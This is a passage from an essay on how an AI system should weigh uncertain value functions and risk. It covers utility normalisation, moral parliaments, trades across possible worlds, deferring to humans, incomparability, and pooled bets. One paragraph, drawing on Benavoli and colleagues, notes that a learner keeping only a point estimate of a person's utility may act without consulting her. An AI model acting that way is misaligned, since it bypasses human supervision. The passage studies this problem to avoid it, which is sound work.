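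Equal ranges don't guarantee equal influence either. In one of their examples, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is about as bad on the first as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so she must tell the truth. The absolutist theory is this influential because it puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other. The capped function similarly puts any rescue of more than a few thousand people close to its maximum.

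Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the *variance*, the average squared distance of a function's values from their mean, which depends on every option and not just the best and worst. Using variance instead of range makes little difference to the choice between the two rescues. If the AI considers rescues of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a billion people equally likely, it gambles only when its credence in the linear function is above about 99.85%, compared with 99.9% for equal ranges.

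The list of possible rescues matters much more. If the AI extends it to a trillion people, the linear function gets roughly a thousandth of its previous weight under either method. If the list has no end, the linear function's range is infinite, and equalising ranges would leave it with no weight. An engineer who wants to give both hypotheses equal influence must therefore first decide how large a rescue the AI should consider, which was much of the original question.

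The engineer could set the scale separately for each decision, using only the options available. With two options, equalizing the functions' ranges gives the same answer as equalizing their variances. The gap between the options becomes the same size under each function, so the decision is a vote weighted by credence, which the capped function wins by 99 to 1 regardless of how much is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that setting the scale this way can also produce circular choices. They prefer a single scale for every decision the AI might face, but admit that this is much harder to use.

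Another proposal, in Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, compares each function's best plan with a lottery in which the AI picks one function at random, according to its credences, and follows it. The AI divides each function by the difference between the scores that function gives to its best plan and to the lottery. For the two rescues, this counts credence twice. The lottery would very probably select the capped function, so the difference is small and dividing by it magnifies the function by about 100. The odds in its favour rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1. Armstrong points out the double counting but isn't sure how serious it is.

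A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory, which avoids relying on remote possibilities. But if a dollar saves a fixed number of people, this is nearly the same as giving the first life saved equal value under every function, and the linear function again determines choices involving many lives.

### Bargaining between the functions

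Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid the need for a common scale by imagining a *moral parliament*, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain and vote as though each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. This assumption gives even a single delegate something to trade.

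Suppose the AI can divide its budget between the two rescues. Moving 1% of the budget to the long shot gives up 50 of the sure 5,000 lives and gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the billion. The parliament has 99 delegates for the capped function and one for the linear function. Without a deal, they expect a 99% chance that all the money goes to the sure rescue and a 1% chance that it all goes to the long shot.

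All the delegates would choose any division that gives the long shot between 1% and 18% of the budget over the lottery. If the long shot gets 10%, the sure rescue shrinks to 4,500 people, but its value on the capped function only falls from 993 to 989, and the chance of saving the billion is ten times what it would be in the lottery.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses bargaining theory to make this more precise. A standard solution, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The long shot gets about 10% of the budget if both sides count equally in that product, and about 1.3% if we weight each side by its credence. We still have to specify what happens without a deal and how credence affects bargaining power, but both versions divide the money. With the same credences, averaging would put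 the whole budget into the long shot on the first scale and into the sure rescue on the second.

Going to an extreme is sometimes the right choice. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that is unsure whether its reward comes from each turn it spends in the left square or the right one. He argues that what looks like single-minded pursuit of one measure can be optimal, and that we fear such behaviour because we know something about the rewards that we haven't included. If people think that putting everything into one rescue is wrong in itself, engineers should include this in the candidate functions instead of relying on the bargaining procedure to supply it.

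The parliament resists fanaticism because raising the number of people at stake from a billion to a trillion doesn't give the linear function any more delegates. But if the AI has one ship and can't divide it, the single delegate can only trade her vote for influence over some other decision. The parliament can also choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, though one that is almost necessary to avoid fanaticism, given the results on timidity and transitivity. Considering many decisions together reduces the problem, and considering all of them at once removes it, but nobody could work out what a parliament that did so would decide.

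### Trades between possible worlds

In 2014, Dai drew a strange conclusion from such bargains. He imagined Tom, who wants as many good lives as possible, and Eve, who cares about herself. Both think the universe is equally likely to support an unimaginably large amount of computation, and therefore of life, or a far smaller but still enormous amount. They could agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe is the smaller one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Both gain in expectation, Eve because she would receive ten times what she might have to pay, and Tom because money can do incomparably more for his aims in the larger universe.

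Delegates in a moral parliament would want to make the same trade. Suppose an AI gives the capped and linear functions equal credence and doesn't know whether the future can hold ten billion people or 10³⁰. At first each side controls half the budget. The delegates agree that the capped side will control all of it if the future is small, and that the linear side will control 60% if it is large. If the AI then learns that the future is small, under the deal it should act entirely on the capped function, even though it still considers the linear one equally likely to be correct.

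Current cosmology suggests that our universe is the smaller kind, so Dai concluded that the delegates who care most about vast numbers of lives would already have traded away their influence here. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* presents this as a reason to act as if the deal had been made, but accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. She could reply that nobody made the deal. Dai said the implication made him more sceptical of moral parliaments, but he also noted that banning trades could lead someone to choose an option that is worse than the alternative under some of her theories and better under none.

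Replacing the parliament with a common scale doesn't remove the difficulty. In a comment on Armstrong's random-choice method, Dai points out that if we set the scale before learning the size of the universe, learning it will shift nearly all our effort either towards total utilitarianism or away from it. Armstrong suggested a separate scale for each possible size, but noticed that this would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones. An AI that sets its scale by imagining rescues of billions could similarly ignore the linear function in every rescue it actually carries out.

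### Asking before acting

The AI could resolve some of this uncertainty by asking her to compare both plans on one screen, with the number each would save and each person's chance of survival. People respond more to size when they see options side by side. To check whether the layout influenced her answer, the AI could ask again on another day, with the plans in reverse order and described by deaths instead of lives saved. If her answers conflicted, it could show her both and ask which she would keep, or whether she would keep both.

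A question about far fewer than a billion people can also separate the two hypotheses. One example is a choice between saving 5,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 20,000. The gamble is worth twice as much as the sure option under the linear function, and about half as much under the capped one. Choosing the gamble would be evidence against a ceiling this low, but not against a ceiling of a million lives.

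The AI should expect to ask more than once. Suppose someone who values lives linearly would take the gamble 90% of the time, and someone with the capped function would take it 10% of the time. If she takes the gamble once, the AI's credence in the linear function rises from 1% to about 8%. If she takes it three times and her answers are independent, it rises to 88%. But if the layout led her to multiply, all three answers would share that fault and count for little more than one.

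The value of asking also depends on the scale. If the functions agree about the first life, learning the truth before choosing between the original plans is worth about 980 lives to the AI, so it would accept a long delay. If they have equal ranges, the information raises the expected value by only about 0.00001, so the AI would hardly wait. Requiring the AI to ask before any irreversible choice on which the hypotheses disagree would avoid this calculation.

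### Deferring outside the data

An AI could also trust a learned curve only within the range of the data behind it. An AI that learned from the bird survey, for example, would consult someone before acting on a judgment about a billion birds. This prevents some of the largest errors, because the capped and linear readings of the survey differ most for huge numbers. But it doesn't help the AI choose between those readings within the range, where they already give different values for 200,000 birds.

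The range has to include probabilities as well as numbers of birds. The survey included no gambles, so it gives the AI no basis for choosing between a sure rescue and a risky one, even at 20,000 birds. The AI also has to check the combined effect of a series of choices, because several small ones can together take it far beyond its data.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse when a robot will defer to a person. The robot observes the person's preferences and can then act, hand the decision to her or do nothing. They prove that if she is rational, the robot will always remain under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it will do so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. A learner that keeps only its best estimate of her utility function may act without consulting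 her if her judgment is worse than its own.

Deferring also has consequences, however. If a ferry sinks while the AI waits for an answer, its default has decided the outcome, and a default of always choosing the sure rescue makes it too cautious. Engineers therefore need to settle the defaults for emergencies in advance. The person the AI consults will also find a billion lives no easier to imagine than survey respondents did. Deferring helps most when it keeps options open until people understand the question better. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly proposes giving each moral theory some resources now and leaving most of the negotiation to the future.

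### Leaving some comparisons open

A person who can't say which plan is better may have no preference for the AI to discover. Benavoli and colleagues object that developers usually make people choose between two answers without letting them say the two are incomparable. They prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational, since she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again.

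A Boltzmann learner would infer that a person who picked each plan half the time values them equally. It could test this by improving one plan slightly. If she values the two equally, raising the sure rescue from 5,000 people to 5,100 should make her prefer it. If she still doesn't prefer it, the plans are probably incomparable to her.

The AI could represent this by keeping both functions and ranking one plan above another only when both agree. Suppose it must choose between saving 5,000 people for certain and a gamble that might save a billion. Both functions rank the certain rescue higher when the gamble's chance of success is below 1 in 200,000, and both rank the gamble higher when that chance is above about 99.3%. Between those limits, the AI has no ranking and must defer.

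That leaves almost every interesting case undecided, mainly because the capped function has such a low ceiling. If the lowest ceiling that engineers considered plausible were a million lives, the AI would take the gamble at any chance above about 0.5%. Evidence that rules out only the most extreme functions could therefore be very useful, even if it never identifies the correct one.

An AI that leaves some comparisons open needs a rule for making a series of choices. It might give up a sure rescue of 5,000 people for the 1 in 1,000 gamble, because it ranks neither above the other, and then give up the gamble for a sure rescue of 4,900 for the same reason. It would end up rescuing 100 fewer people without having swapped any plan for one it ranked lower. To prevent this, it can remember the options it has turned down and refuse any option that is worse than one of them.

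### Copying users or setting a standard

How an AI should handle risk also depends on whom it works for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* gets its attitude from the developer, who may offer a menu of cautious and bold versions. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a proxy that copies its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.

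The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious woman learns that her adviser secretly staked her retirement savings on a very risky bet and won. She has lost nothing if caution is only her strategy for getting money. But if she minds having her savings put at risk, she has lost something despite the win, and a proxy would serve her better.

A proxy managing someone's savings would have to decide which of her attitudes to copy. She might choose the safer option for every investment yet dread being poor at 70, which those choices make more likely. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's illustration in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest losses along the way are 14% and 44.4%, respectively. Shown these figures, she can choose from a menu of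 portfolios herself. Letting her choose suits savings well because she bears the result and has good reasons to value extra money less as she gets richer.

For a public rescue budget, it isn't clear whom a proxy should copy. The official in charge may dread a headline saying that nobody survived, but the people in danger didn't agree to be put at greater risk because of her dread. A menu doesn't help either, because one choice applies to everybody. Some public standard seems necessary, and Buchak, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, offers a candidate. She argues that when we choose for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we must adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

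If an AI applied that attitude to the number of people saved, it would save 400 of 500 people for certain rather than take a 90% chance of saving them all. It could instead apply the attitude to each person's own prospects. If everyone faces the same danger, the gamble raises each person's chance of living from 80% to 90%. Each person would prefer it however cautious they are, because the only possible outcomes for them are living and dying. The AI then doesn't have to learn anyone's attitude to risk.

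### Many small bets

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. In one choice, option A gave an even chance of $2.00 or $1.60, and option B an even chance of $3.85 or $0.10. B pays 17.5 cents more on average, but a cautious person may prefer A.

An assistant that books tickets and compares prices may face thousands of such choices for the same user. If it copied her caution and chose A 10,000 times, it would earn her about $18,000. Choosing B every time would earn her about $19,750, and the difference would almost certainly be within a few hundred dollars of $1,750. The gain from choosing B grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical random variation grows only with the square root of that number. So the assistant has reason to be bolder in each choice than she would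 be when considering it alone.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this reasoning in 1963. A colleague had refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept 100 of them. Suppose he would refuse a single toss however much money he had. After 99 tosses he would want to skip the last one whatever had happened, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same argument he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The 100 tosses together have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, but if he maximises expected utility, he should still refuse them.

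The proof is correct, but it applies only if he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the tosses could bring him to. The function 1 − e^(−0.01w), which Forethought proposed for an AI's own wealth, meets this condition, so an AI with that function should refuse both one toss and 100. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth refuses a single toss only if she has less than $200. If she has ordinary savings and still refuses, her caution probably comes from disliking each loss or from considering each bet alone. An assistant could reduce either effect by reporting only the monthly total, but it should ask first, because she may object to the risks themselves.

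Sharing bets among people is different from one person taking more of them. Suppose 100 people with Forethought's utility function agree to split the results of 100 tosses equally. Each person bears a hundredth of every toss, expects to win $50, and values her share as much as a certain payment of about $48.87. Samuelson's argument doesn't apply, because nobody faces 100 whole tosses. Without such an agreement, if an AI took one toss for each person, its developer would see a steady average profit while about half its users lost $100 each.

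The bets also have to be independent. If copies of one AI share a mistaken belief about prices, they may all lose together. For 10,000 independent tosses, the average result typically varies by about $1.50. A correlation of 1% between the tosses raises this to about $15, and further tosses hardly reduce it.

Rescue services can pool risks too. Suppose a coastguard's AI handles 1,000 accidents a year, each with five people in the water. In each case it can save four for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all five. If it values saving n people at n^0.4 and considers each accident separately, it always takes the sure option and saves 4,000. If it applies the same curve to the year's total, it takes the risky option and saves about 4,500, give or take 50 or so. An AI that is cautious about the total therefore takes the risk in each rescue. Samuelson's condition fails here because, once the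 AI has saved a few hundred people, the curve is almost straight over the next five.

This reasoning doesn't extend to the charity's choice between saving 5,000 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion. Results would become predictable only over many thousands of independent gambles like this, and there are only about eight billion people to save.
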